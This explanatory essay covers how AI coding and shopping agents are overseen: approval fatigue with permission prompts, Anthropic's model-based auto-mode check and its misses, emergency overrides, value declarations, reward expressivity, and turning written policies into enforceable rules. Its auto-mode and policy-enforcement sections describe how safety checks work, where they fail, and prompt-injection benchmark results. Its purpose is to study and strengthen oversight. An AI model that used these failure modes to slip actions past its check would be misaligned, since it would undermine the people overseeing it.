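A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people weren't reading the prompts. If only 10 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Anthropic reported a more informative experiment alongside the August figure. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked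 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed.

The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is often called approval fatigue. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that replaced the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful with code they would have to repair themselves. Still, the gap is large, and a lack of personal stake alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions.

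In the example with 10 violations, the trigger sends a reviewer 9.5 of them, along with 99 harmless actions. If the reviewer catches 13.6 percent, as the testers did, only about 1.3 violations are stopped. The narrower rule from the earlier table, which covers only new payees at night, would send about 26 requests, including 6 violations. It would stop more violations if the lighter workload raised the reviewer's catch rate to about 22 percent. An operator who wants to stop as many violations as possible may therefore do better with a trigger that flags fewer of them.

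The kind of question seems to matter too. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't directly measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed certain shell commands, and these rules were often broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. When an agent asks too often, people can end up removing the rule that makes it ask.

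### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with "auto mode", in which a language model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March. It became generally available in July, and from 14 August it was the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans.

Ordinary rules still apply before the two-stage check. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files, search and edit inside the project without a model reviewing those actions, and users can allow other specific actions. Auto mode sets aside rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. The remaining actions go to the check, which reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

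When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the program stops instead. Under the old rule, a single command was enough to involve a person. Now, when the check blocks an action by mistake, the agent usually just has to try once more, and no person has to step in.

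Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

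In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

### Emergency overrides

An escalation rule stops an action until a person approves it. Hospitals have long used the opposite arrangement, an emergency override that lets a person do something the rules would refuse, with the review left until later. Staff call this "breaking the glass". *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis, getting the information matters more than privacy.

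Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records and found that staff used access exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite that study as showing that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45 percent of users had done this.

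In principle, someone reviews each override afterwards and follows up any abuse. Yeng and colleagues note that the log contains so many overrides that finding the malicious ones by hand may not be feasible. The auditor, like a user with too many prompts, has to find a few bad cases among thousands of ordinary ones.

The exceptions on Mavračić's policy cards are harder to obtain. The triage card's exception for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and requires two people's approval and a callback reference. On the bank's card, any override without two people's approval is a critical failure that triggers an immediate review. These requirements should prevent routine use, but a nurse alone at a remote clinic at night may be unable to find a second approver, whereas self-authorisation would let the nurse act at once.

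The time limit on exceptions is also weaker than it looks. The schema accepts any whole number followed by m, h, d or y, so an exception can last 50 years ("50y"), and "m" could mean minutes or months. Mavračić also describes no rule that stops staff from renewing a 12-hour exception twice a day.

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes limiting an override with a signed token that gives access only to records relevant to the emergency, and only for a set time. The system has to infer the type of emergency, so a wrong inference could hide a record the doctor needs.

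Frequent overrides are useful evidence about the rules. If nurses on one ward break the glass every day to read the same type of record, they probably need ordinary access to it. The 2009 thesis recommends fitting access rules more closely to how care proceeds. Operators could use escalations the same way. If a person has approved the same request 200 times without a problem, it may be better to permit it than to keep asking.

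### What the agent has to notice first

Suppose a student writes to the head of a research group to move a meeting, and mentions that he may not come back next term. Her agent finds a new time and sends a friendly reply without asking her. None of the usual triggers for asking applies, because the sender is known, the agent's confidence is high, the message is complete, and she can move the meeting again. But she would have wanted to know that the student may not come back.

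Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons that are close to a single action from reasons that are more distant. A person's wish to hold a meeting on Thursday is the first kind, and her commitment to looking after her students is the second. An agent can respond correctly to the first kind every time and still fail to respond to the second.

She could add a rule that the agent must tell her if a student might leave. That is a semantic predicate, so the agent or another model would have to recognise it in messages that may only hint at it. The rule also wouldn't cover other things she hadn't thought of. A broader instruction, to ask about anything she would want to know, covers every case, but the agent has to work out which cases those are. A human assistant learns much of this by working with her, and she can ask whether the assistant sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that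 she can't rely on either of these with an AI agent, so they want her to make such commitments explicit beforehand.

The triage card's red flag has the same weakness. Software can easily check for the flag once it exists, but something first has to recognise the symptom as a warning sign. Suppose a 70-year-old describes the pain of a heart attack as indigestion, and the assistant records it that way with a confidence of 0.9. It records no red flag or chest pain, so if the vital signs are complete, it doesn't ask a clinician.

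## What a list of values tells the agent

A rule applies only to the cases its conditions describe. A value declaration has no conditions, so it could help with any case, including those the operator never thought of. The shopping assistant's card declares principal benefit, transparency and minimal data. These are easy to apply when they all favour the same option, but otherwise the assistant also needs to know how to choose between them.

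### One purchase, three ways to write the values

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp. Offer A costs 100 dollars, and the shop asks for an email address. Offer B costs 60 dollars, but the shop also asks for a phone number and a date of birth. Both prices are within the spending limit, so the rules don't determine which one the agent should choose.

Transparency doesn't help the assistant choose, since it can be open about either purchase. Principal benefit seems to favour B, which saves 40 dollars, and minimal data favours A, which shares two fewer details. Even that takes some interpretation, because if the household cares about its privacy, withholding those two details also benefits the principal.

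An unordered list of values doesn't settle the choice between A and B. It only lets the assistant rule out an offer that is worse than another on at least one value and better on none. If a third shop charged 110 dollars and asked for four details, the assistant could reject its offer because A is better on both counts.

With a strict order, the assistant compares offers on the first value and uses the next one only to break a tie. If minimal data comes first, it would pick A even if B were free. If price comes first, it would pick B even if A cost only a cent more, and since prices rarely match to the cent, privacy would almost never affect a purchase.

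With weights, the operator puts a price *w* on each detail, and the assistant picks the offer with the lower total:

- **Offer A:** 100 + *w*
- **Offer B:** 60 + 3*w*

B is lower when 2*w* is less than 40, so the assistant picks B if a detail is worth less than 20 dollars and A if it is worth more.

| Format | Choice | What the operator commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered list | None | Letting the agent settle every conflict |
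| Strict order, minimal data first | A | No saving justifies one more detail |
| Strict order, price first | B | One cent outweighs any number of details |
| Weights | B if a detail is worth less than 20 dollars | Every detail has the same price, whether it is an email address or a date of birth |

The strict order can amount to an extreme weight, even though it contains no numbers and so looks less demanding than the weights. If prices never differ by more than 500 dollars, ranking minimal data above price gives the same choices as pricing each detail at 501 dollars. Few households would agree to that figure if asked directly.

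### What software does with declared values

The card in Mnemom's protocol has a list of declared values and a list of things that conflict with them. Neither list is ordered or weighted. Software uses the lists in two ways.

The checker that compares the agent's log with its card also looks at which values the agent lists as applied. In Mnemom's example log entry, the assistant scores one product 0.85 and another 0.72, and recommends the first. The entry records that the second was sponsored content and that the assistant marked it down because of principal benefit. The scores come from the agent, since the card has no formula for them. An assistant that bought the lamp from A could log "minimal data" as its reason, and one that bought it from B could log "principal benefit". Both values are on the card, so either entry would pass this check.

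The other use is a coherence check, which compares two agents' cards before they work together. It takes both cards and a description of the task, and returns whether the agents are compatible, a score and any conflicts. *Trust Protocols for Anthropic/OpenAI/Gemini* (2026), by the protocol's author, alexgarden, gives an example in which the check reports low coherence because one agent values "move fast" and the other "rollback safety".

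That could be a useful warning, but whether these values conflict depends on the task. Agents can restart a server quickly and still undo the step, whereas they may be unable to reverse a quick deletion of a database. The check could account for this because it receives a description of the task, but the cards don't specify which tasks make the two values conflict.

Two agents can also declare the same values and still disagree. If both list principal benefit and minimal data, but one values a detail at 5 dollars and the other at 50, they will choose different lamps. Comparing their lists can't reveal this difference because neither card records how much weight each value gets.

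A more basic problem with the list of conflicts is that sellers declare their own values. The household's card lists hidden fees and deceptive marketing, but a seller that hides fees is unlikely to declare "hidden fees" as a value. Mnemom acknowledges that the check covers only declared values and doesn't establish whether an agent holds them or will act on them.

The values play no visible part in the launch post's main example. A customer-support agent declares accuracy, empathy and privacy as its values. When a customer asks for refunds on three orders, the agent considers using a payments tool. A companion system that reads the agent's reasoning reports a violation, citing the card's ban on access to payment data rather than any of the three values.

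Mavračić's policy card comes closer to a strict order. An obligation with the proposed tag for high ethical priority would override competing performance goals. If the bank tags its duty to tell customers about fees, the agent may not skip the notice, however much time that would save.

The tag doesn't help when two tagged obligations conflict. Suppose the bank must check that it treats ethnic groups equally and must also collect as little personal data as possible. The first duty requires data on ethnicity, which the second discourages the bank from collecting. If both are tagged "high", the tags don't rank one above the other. The proposal also doesn't specify whether a tagged obligation overrides a rule that denies an action.

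### Scoring a rule against a value

These formats record values and rules separately, without calculating how well a rule serves a value. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to calculate this. It describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value is a preference between states. For a given person and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that records how much better s′ is than s. A norm, which is a rule about behaviour, changes where actions lead. For example, under a 20 percent income tax, being paid adds only 80 percent of the salary to a person's money.

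To score a norm, they consider all the paths that are possible when it applies and take the average preference per step:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

A positive score means that steps under the norm tend to improve things according to the value. There are usually too many paths to list, so the proposed method samples some at random and limits their length.

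For the lamp, each purchase is one step. Suppose each detail disclosed scores −0.1 on minimal data, and each dollar saved compared with A scores +0.01 on price. The two possible norms then score as follows.

| Norm | Minimal data | Price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheapest (offer B) | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.05 |
| Disclose the least (offer A) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |

"Buy the cheapest" has the higher average only because of the scales. Here, a detail counts as much as 10 dollars. If a dollar saved counted for 0.005, a detail would count as much as 20 dollars and the norms would tie. If a dollar counted for less, "disclose the least" would win. Putting both values on a scale from −1 to 1 makes them look comparable, but somebody still has to decide how many dollars a detail is worth.

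Sierra and colleagues leave open how to combine preferences across values and people. They mention that a simple average gives the same result whether values or people are combined first, but that other methods may not. Suppose one member of a household rates an offer +1 for privacy and −1 for price, and another rates it −1 and +1. They agree to average across values but to take the lower score across people, so that nobody does too badly. If they average each person's ratings first, both people get 0, so the result is 0. If they take the lower score for each value first, both values get −1, so the result is −1.

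Sierra and colleagues also tested how much the definition of a value matters. In their simulation, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 9. The norms are three tax systems: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 5 from earnings of 9, 3 from earnings of 6 and nothing from earnings of 3. The researchers scored each system for "equality" under four definitions, using 20,000 sampled paths of 10 games.

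One definition measures the gap between the players' totals as a share of the larger total. Suppose neither player cooperates in the first game and only one does in the second. Without tax, the totals are 3 and 12, a gap of 75 percent. The flat tax shrinks both totals by the same proportion, to 2 and 8, so the gap stays at 75 percent. With the incremental tax, the totals are 3 and 7, a gap of 57 percent. When one player in the simulation always cooperated and the other chose at random, the incremental tax also came first under this definition, and the other two systems tied.

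Under another definition of equality, the player who always cooperates cares only about personal gain, and the incremental tax then ranks last for the same behaviour. This is barely a definition of equality, but the two intermediate definitions, which mix equality with personal gain, showed no difference between the taxes in this setting.

Some of the rankings also seem to depend on how much money the players start with. The last definition measures a gain as a share of the player's new total. A player who always cooperates earns 6 or nothing without tax, 4 or nothing with the flat tax, and 3 or nothing with the incremental tax. If the player starts from zero, the proportions are the same in all three cases, so they should tie. The paper ranks no tax first and the incremental tax last, which is what one would expect if players start with a positive amount, but it doesn't specify one.

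*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies a similar score to a self-driving car. The norm "always drive slow" scores 0 for safety, and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The formula measures changes in safety, so the slow car scores 0 for staying safe, as a parked car would.

Averaging over steps can also hide a rare disaster. In Barez and Torr's example, moving from safe to unsafe counts for −0.2 and moving from unsafe to an accident counts for −0.4. If a trip has 98 safe steps before those two, its average is −0.006, very close to the score of a trip without an accident. An operator who cares mainly about accidents would do better to count them separately. Barez and Torr say that nobody has yet tested their formalism empirically and that it doesn't represent uncertainty about people's preferences.

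Osman, one of Sierra's co-authors, later returned to the question of what a value is. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) write that nobody had proposed a foundational computational model of human values, despite all the work on value alignment. They base their own model on research in social psychology.

### Choices that weights can't produce

Sometimes operators can't find a set of weights that fits because none exists. Suppose a third shop sells the lamp for 85 dollars and asks for an email address and a phone number (offer C). The household prefers C to both A and B because it doesn't mind giving a phone number to save 15 dollars, but doesn't want to give a date of birth to save another 25.

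For C to beat A, 85 + 2*w* must be less than 100 + *w*, so a detail must be worth less than 15 dollars. For C to beat B, 85 + 2*w* must be less than 60 + 3*w*, so a detail must be worth more than 25 dollars. No weight satisfies both, so whatever single weight the household wrote down, the assistant would never buy C while A and B were available.

A richer format solves this particular problem. Suppose a phone number costs 10 dollars and a date of birth costs 30. Leaving out the email address, which all three offers require, A and B each come to 100 dollars and C comes to 95. The household has to provide two figures instead of one.

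Similar limits apply to objectives that unfold over several steps. In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a number, called a reward, after each step, and the agent learns to maximise the expected total, usually giving later rewards less weight. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, and a ranking of sequences of steps. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

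In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions and must take a different action in each state. Similarly, a household might have an assistant that orders from a grocer and then a baker, and want it to give the family's phone number to exactly one of them in case of problems. The assistant's state records only which shop it is dealing with. Let *g* and *b* be the extra rewards for giving the number to the grocer and to the baker, after any discount for later steps.

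| Who gets the number | Extra reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No |
| Grocer only | *g* | Yes |
| Baker only | *b* | Yes |
| Both | *g* + *b* | No |

*b* must be positive for "baker only" to beat "neither", but negative for "grocer only" to beat "both". No reward satisfies both conditions, although the task takes one short sentence to describe.

The household could solve this by adding to the state whether the assistant has already given out the number. The reward could then be positive for the first shop and negative for the second. As with the daily spending cap, the task can be expressed once the software keeps the right record. But Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on the whole history are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

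Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly all the settings they tried, there were some sets it couldn't express. The share it could express fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike, though they caution that this trend may depend on the environments they chose.

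Operators of today's agents mostly write instructions for a language model rather than rewards for training one. These results still matter if operators want a single score to rank an agent's options, because the inequalities are the same whoever does the ranking.

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms for finite environments. Given a task of one of these three types, the algorithms turn it into a set of inequalities and, in a reasonable amount of time, either find a suitable reward or report that none exists. An operator could set weights in a similar way, by saying which of a few sample offers she would take instead of guessing what a detail is worth. If she prefers A to B, a detail is worth more than 20 dollars to her. If she prefers C to both, the software can report that one weight won't be enough.

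But her answers might not carry over to other shops. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. They conclude that the designer has to know precisely which environment the agent will be in. The designer of a shopping assistant that keeps finding new shops doesn't know this.

### Why not use a more expressive format?

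*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines these limits in more detail. It derives conditions for when a Markov reward can express three types of task: those with several objectives, those where risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. "Always keep enough money to pay the rent" is a modal task if it means that the assistant must always be able to pay, whether or not it ever does.

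*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of writing an objective, pair by pair. These include Markov rewards, temporal logic (formulas about what must always or eventually happen), separate rewards that the designer combines, and reward machines, which add a small memory of the agent's progress. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more. But none of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

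More expressive formats are often harder to write. If shops ask for ten kinds of personal detail, an operator needs ten weights. Some details are more sensitive together, such as a name and a date of birth, and a weight for every pair adds 45 more. She could instead rank the agent's possible behaviours directly, which lets her express any preference between them. But an agent with ten states and three actions in each has 59,049 possible behaviours, even if it always does the same thing in the same state.

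Levels such as "high" and "low" are easier for people to read than numbers, but it can be harder to work out which level each item should have. Abel and colleagues' algorithm must be able to choose any number as a reward. If rewards are limited to a set of allowed values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

An agent's choice is also harder to check when the format captures more of what people mean. An auditor can recompute a weighted total from the offers and the weights. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* instead uses "values cards", which a chatbot based on GPT-4 writes after interviewing someone about an actual choice. Each card describes how a value balances different concerns and what it leads the person to pay attention to. A household's card might explain that it gives out contact details freely but is careful with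 anything a thief could use to impersonate someone. That description explains why the household prefers C, and it would apply to details that nobody has assigned a weight. But a person or a language model has to apply it to each offer, so two auditors could reach different conclusions.

### What a bare list is good for

An unordered list works well when the values don't conflict. Suppose a shop has already ticked a box that lets it share the customer's details with "partners", and the card has no rule about such boxes. The value "minimal data" favours clearing the box and no other value favours leaving it ticked, so the assistant should clear it. Small decisions like this are common in online shopping, and no operator would write a rule for each.

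Values can also help an agent interpret the rules it has. For example, if the household's ban on subscriptions came with a reason, the assistant could tell whether the ban covers free stock alerts. "Principal benefit" is too broad to settle this, because it could support either reading. Attaching a value to a specific rule, as in "no subscriptions, to avoid recurring charges", would be more useful than listing values for the whole card. The card already has a reason field for its escalation trigger but not for its forbidden actions.

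A public list also lets other people hold the operator to its stated values. If a company declares transparency and its assistant promotes products for an undisclosed commission, a customer can point to the declaration. Specific entries are better for this, because a customer can check a bill for hidden fees but would struggle to prove a lack of "principal benefit". The log entry about sponsored content helps in the same way, because it records a reason that someone can dispute, although it doesn't prove that the assistant chose well.

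In *HADA*, Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) go further by linking values to actions. An organisation turns its ethical principles into machine-readable policies and records which actions follow from each principle. Their prototype is built around a bank's loan-scoring model, with separate agents for roles such as business manager, auditor and ethics lead. In scripted scenarios, the people in these roles could trace values through the system and correct a bias involving ZIP codes. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta judged the prototype against their own objectives by watching these walkthroughs and inspecting logs, so the result shows that the approach can work in a demonstration. The bank's scoring model still makes the loan decisions, but the ethics lead can contest them by citing a declared value.

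## How much of a written policy survives translation into rules

The shopping assistant's card is short enough to write by hand. Companies more often start with pages of prose that someone has to turn into rules, such as an airline's refund policy or a hospital's instructions for handling records. Coverage is the share of a written policy's requirements that have a rule. Several groups measured coverage, or something close to it, in 2026. Their figures vary from about 22 percent to more than 90 percent, largely because they counted different things.

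### Requirements precise enough to check

Nobody can write a rule for a requirement that is too vague to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) looks for checkable requirements in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI agents. It covers 80 benchmarks, published up to March 2026, that test the safety or security of agents with tools. The table shows what kind of requirement each benchmark gives the agent.

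| Safety or security requirements | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 61% |
| General goals only | 19 | 24% |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 5 | 6% |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

One benchmark in the largest group requires the agent to refuse to forge a passport, although its instructions never state that safety comes before obedience. A typical general goal is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe". Software can check an airline benchmark's rule that the agent may not cancel a booking if the customer has already flown part of the trip.

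All five benchmarks with rules for the agent are for specialised agents, which have one job and a fixed set of tools. It is much easier to list what can go wrong with a dozen airline tools than with the whole internet. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents have no such rules.

Hong and colleagues tried to work out the missing rules from the test data, but the data was sometimes inconsistent. In a benchmark for sales software, no sensible rule explains why the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions" but should answer almost the same question when the wording is "after assessing recent discussions".

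These figures show that coverage often can't be measured, because the written policies contain nothing precise to cover. However, benchmarks reflect the interests of researchers, and a company that is accountable for its agent may write its policy more carefully.

### What code can enforce in three policies

Hong and colleagues then went through three policies requirement by requirement. The policies were for an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant that works with electronic medical records. The medical-records benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules, and an automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them, added another 38.

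The analysis excluded entries that only give information, that no agent could fulfil through its behaviour, or that didn't fit the available tools. Each of the remaining 126 requirements was then assessed for whether ordinary program code could enforce it.

| Policy | Entries | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
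| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

All but 5 of the 93 requirements need only simple code. Most often, the code checks a tool call, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. It can also restrict the format of the agent's output, ask the user for confirmation, or show a fixed message instead of one the agent writes. The other five requirements, all medical, need software that controls the order of actions or tracks where information goes.

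The 33 requirements that code can't enforce fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as requiring the medical assistant to stay neutral. Some forbid the agent to make things up. Some set the order of a conversation, such as requiring the airline's agent to ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. A gate that checks tool calls can't enforce that order, because the agent may ask both questions before it calls any tool. The rest need common sense. For instance, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and someone has to judge what counts as asking.

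Hong and colleagues point out that an operator could make the last rule enforceable by rewording it. The software could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would raise coverage by one requirement, but a customer who wrote "please pay for my hotel" would get no compensation despite asking for it explicitly.

A requirement can also count as enforceable before anyone has written the code for it. For the medical policy, Hong and colleagues wrote checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, and the benchmark's software already handled one more. The other ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Counting only requirements with working code lowers the total from 93 to 83 of 126, or 66 percent.

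They also tested how enforcement affects an agent's work. The agents always had the full policy in their instructions. In half of the comparison, code also blocked any call that broke an enforceable requirement.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no code | Tasks completed, no code | Tasks completed, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
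| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the code in place, no run contained a violation, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted only violations that the code blocks. The task completion rates are more informative. They rose in every row, although the airline differences could be due to chance. The medical gain could be too, if the comparison is with the benchmark's original, more general tools, with which the agent completed 64 percent of tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps a blocked agent see which requirement it broke and try something else, instead of finishing with the wrong result.

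Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), enforcement raised average task completion across three models from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. On a prompt injection benchmark, however, a policy that tracks where the information behind an action came from lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7 to 62.5 percent, while cutting successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent.

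The difference probably comes from how the tasks are scored. An airline agent that gives a forbidden refund also fails the task, so a rule that stops the refund pushes the agent towards the right answer. In the prompt-injection tests, an action can look suspicious because of where its data came from and still be what the user asked for.

### Instruction files from 64 software projects

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. These files are closer to what operators write in practice. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 84 of them, collected from 64 popular projects in May 2026. Language models split the text into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people checked a sample of 100.

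Of these statements, 1,361 are policies, meaning they require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent might do. The others describe the project. Zheng and colleagues sorted the policies by what a program would have to observe to tell whether the agent had complied.

| What a check has to observe | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
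| The contents of a file | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another | 38% |
| One event | Never push changes directly to the main branch | 29% |
| Several events | Run the full test suite before committing | 16% |

The last three rows add up to 83 percent, or 1,127 policies that a system could observe. Rules about several events are the smallest group, but 81 percent of the projects have at least one such rule.

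A program that can observe the right events still needs to know exactly what to look for. Only 26.4 percent of the 1,127 observable policies are self-contained, which means that the text gives every command, file path or pattern that a rule would need. Another 64.2 percent depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4 percent depend on the current task. For example, a ban on updating other people's code packages "without approval" depends on what the user has approved. The share of all policies that someone could turn into fixed rules without further context is therefore:

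- **Self-contained policies:** 26.4% of 1,127 ≈ 298
- **Share of all policies:** 298 / 1,361 ≈ 22%

About 218 of these 298 self-contained policies are about the contents of files, which is 42 percent of the 520 policies on that subject. The other 80 or so cover which commands the agent may run, which files it may touch and what it may connect to. They make up only about 6 percent of all the policies, although people usually have rules of this sort in mind when they talk about controlling an agent.

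An agent that can read the project can often find the missing facts itself. Zheng and colleagues had such an agent translate all 607 policies about events into their own rule language. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. However, about two thirds of the clauses it wrote notify the agent of a problem without blocking anything.

A rule can also compile but be wrong. In a further test, a different model translated 38 of the policies, and the researchers replayed 190 recorded runs against the results. The system reached the right outcome in 75.8 percent of them, counting a violation as resolved only if the agent then complied. It intervened in 88 of the 114 runs that broke a policy, but it also interfered with 18 of the 76 that didn't, in 17 cases because the translated rule was too broad. After the translator revised its rules once using the 28 runs the system had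 got wrong by missing a violation, 26 of them came out right. The revised rules might do less well on runs the translator hadn't studied.

### From a sentence to a rule

Software that translates policies automatically usually works in four steps. Different errors arise at each step, and later steps catch only some of them.

The first step is to extract the terms. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) splits a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them into a permission and a prohibition. For each one, a language model fills in who may or may not do what to which resource, under what condition and for what purpose. This step can easily lose conditions. If the model misses "for their own patients" in "nurses may read prescriptions for their own patients", the resulting rule will be too broad. The tool may also classify a sentence as not being a policy,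 in which case the sentence never becomes a rule.

Next, a model drafts the rule. It may receive a list of permitted names, so that it can't refer to a "department" that the organisation's software doesn't record. But it can still choose the wrong name from the list. If it translates "the assigned nurse" as anyone whose role is "nurse", every nurse gets access. Errors in bans are less obvious. A model may write a policy that refuses requests by default and leave out the rule that forbids the action. This policy refuses the action on its own, but if another policy permits the action, no prohibition overrides that permission.

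The third step is to check syntax and conflicts, which programs do reliably without a language model. They find misspelt names, rules that can never apply and rules that contradict one another. But a rule that is too broad usually looks normal. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives the example of a rule that opens a patient's whole record when the original sentence only lets someone see the patient's identification number. When researchers deliberately put errors of this kind into correct policies, an earlier system's structural tests found only 9.2 percent of them.

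The last step compares each rule's meaning with its source. Habib and colleagues turn the rule back into an English sentence and use a language model to check whether the original states it. This check found 94.6 percent of 650 planted errors. On the system's real output, it flagged 75 of 714 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. In three of the five it missed, the rule had dropped a condition. Such an omission is easy to overlook because a sentence that lets students register until a deadline does, in a sense, state that students can register.

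Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that each rule has support in the text and that each requirement in the text has a rule. The first check can't find a requirement that the translator skipped, because there is no rule to examine. They add that enforcement can't recover a condition that the translation left out.

### Why the accuracy figures differ so much

The published accuracy figures for these pipelines are hard to compare, even though the three studies below all use sentences from a collection called ACRE.

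| Study | What counts as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prose2Policy*, March | The rule compiles | 389 accepted statements | 95.3% |
| *Prose2Policy*, March | It allows a request that it should allow | 371 compiled policies | 82.2% |
| *Prose2Policy*, March | It refuses a request that it should refuse | 371 compiled policies | 98.9% |
| Habib and colleagues, November | It matches an annotator's rules exactly | 714 sentences | 44.5% |
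| Habib and colleagues, November | It is faithful to the sentence | 714 sentences | 95.7% |

The two figures near 95 percent measure different things. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's figure is the share of accepted statements for which the software produced valid code. They started with 485 statements and set 96 aside as too ambiguous. The 305 policies that correctly allowed a request are 63 percent of the original 485.

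*Prose2Policy* also generates its tests from the same extracted terms as its rules. If the extraction loses "for their own patients", the tests lose it too, and a rule that lets nurses read every patient's prescriptions passes. The tests for refused requests are easy to pass, since a policy that refused everything would pass them all. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failures on permitted requests mainly to badly generated tests, so the 82.2 percent may be too low, although the shared terms may also make it too high.

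Their follow-up that September, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), used a stricter measure. A policy had to compile and pass a style check and both kinds of test, and statements that the software rejected counted as failures. The software succeeded on 50.3 percent of 372 statements, compared with 15.3 percent when the same model received a single simple prompt. Most of the failures were the 166 statements it rejected for lack of a clear subject, action or resource, although the collection's human labellers had identified all three in each of them. About 91 percent of the statements it accepted passed.

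This test would not catch a condition that the model had invented, because the software adjusts the request to satisfy the rule's conditions before testing that the policy allows it.

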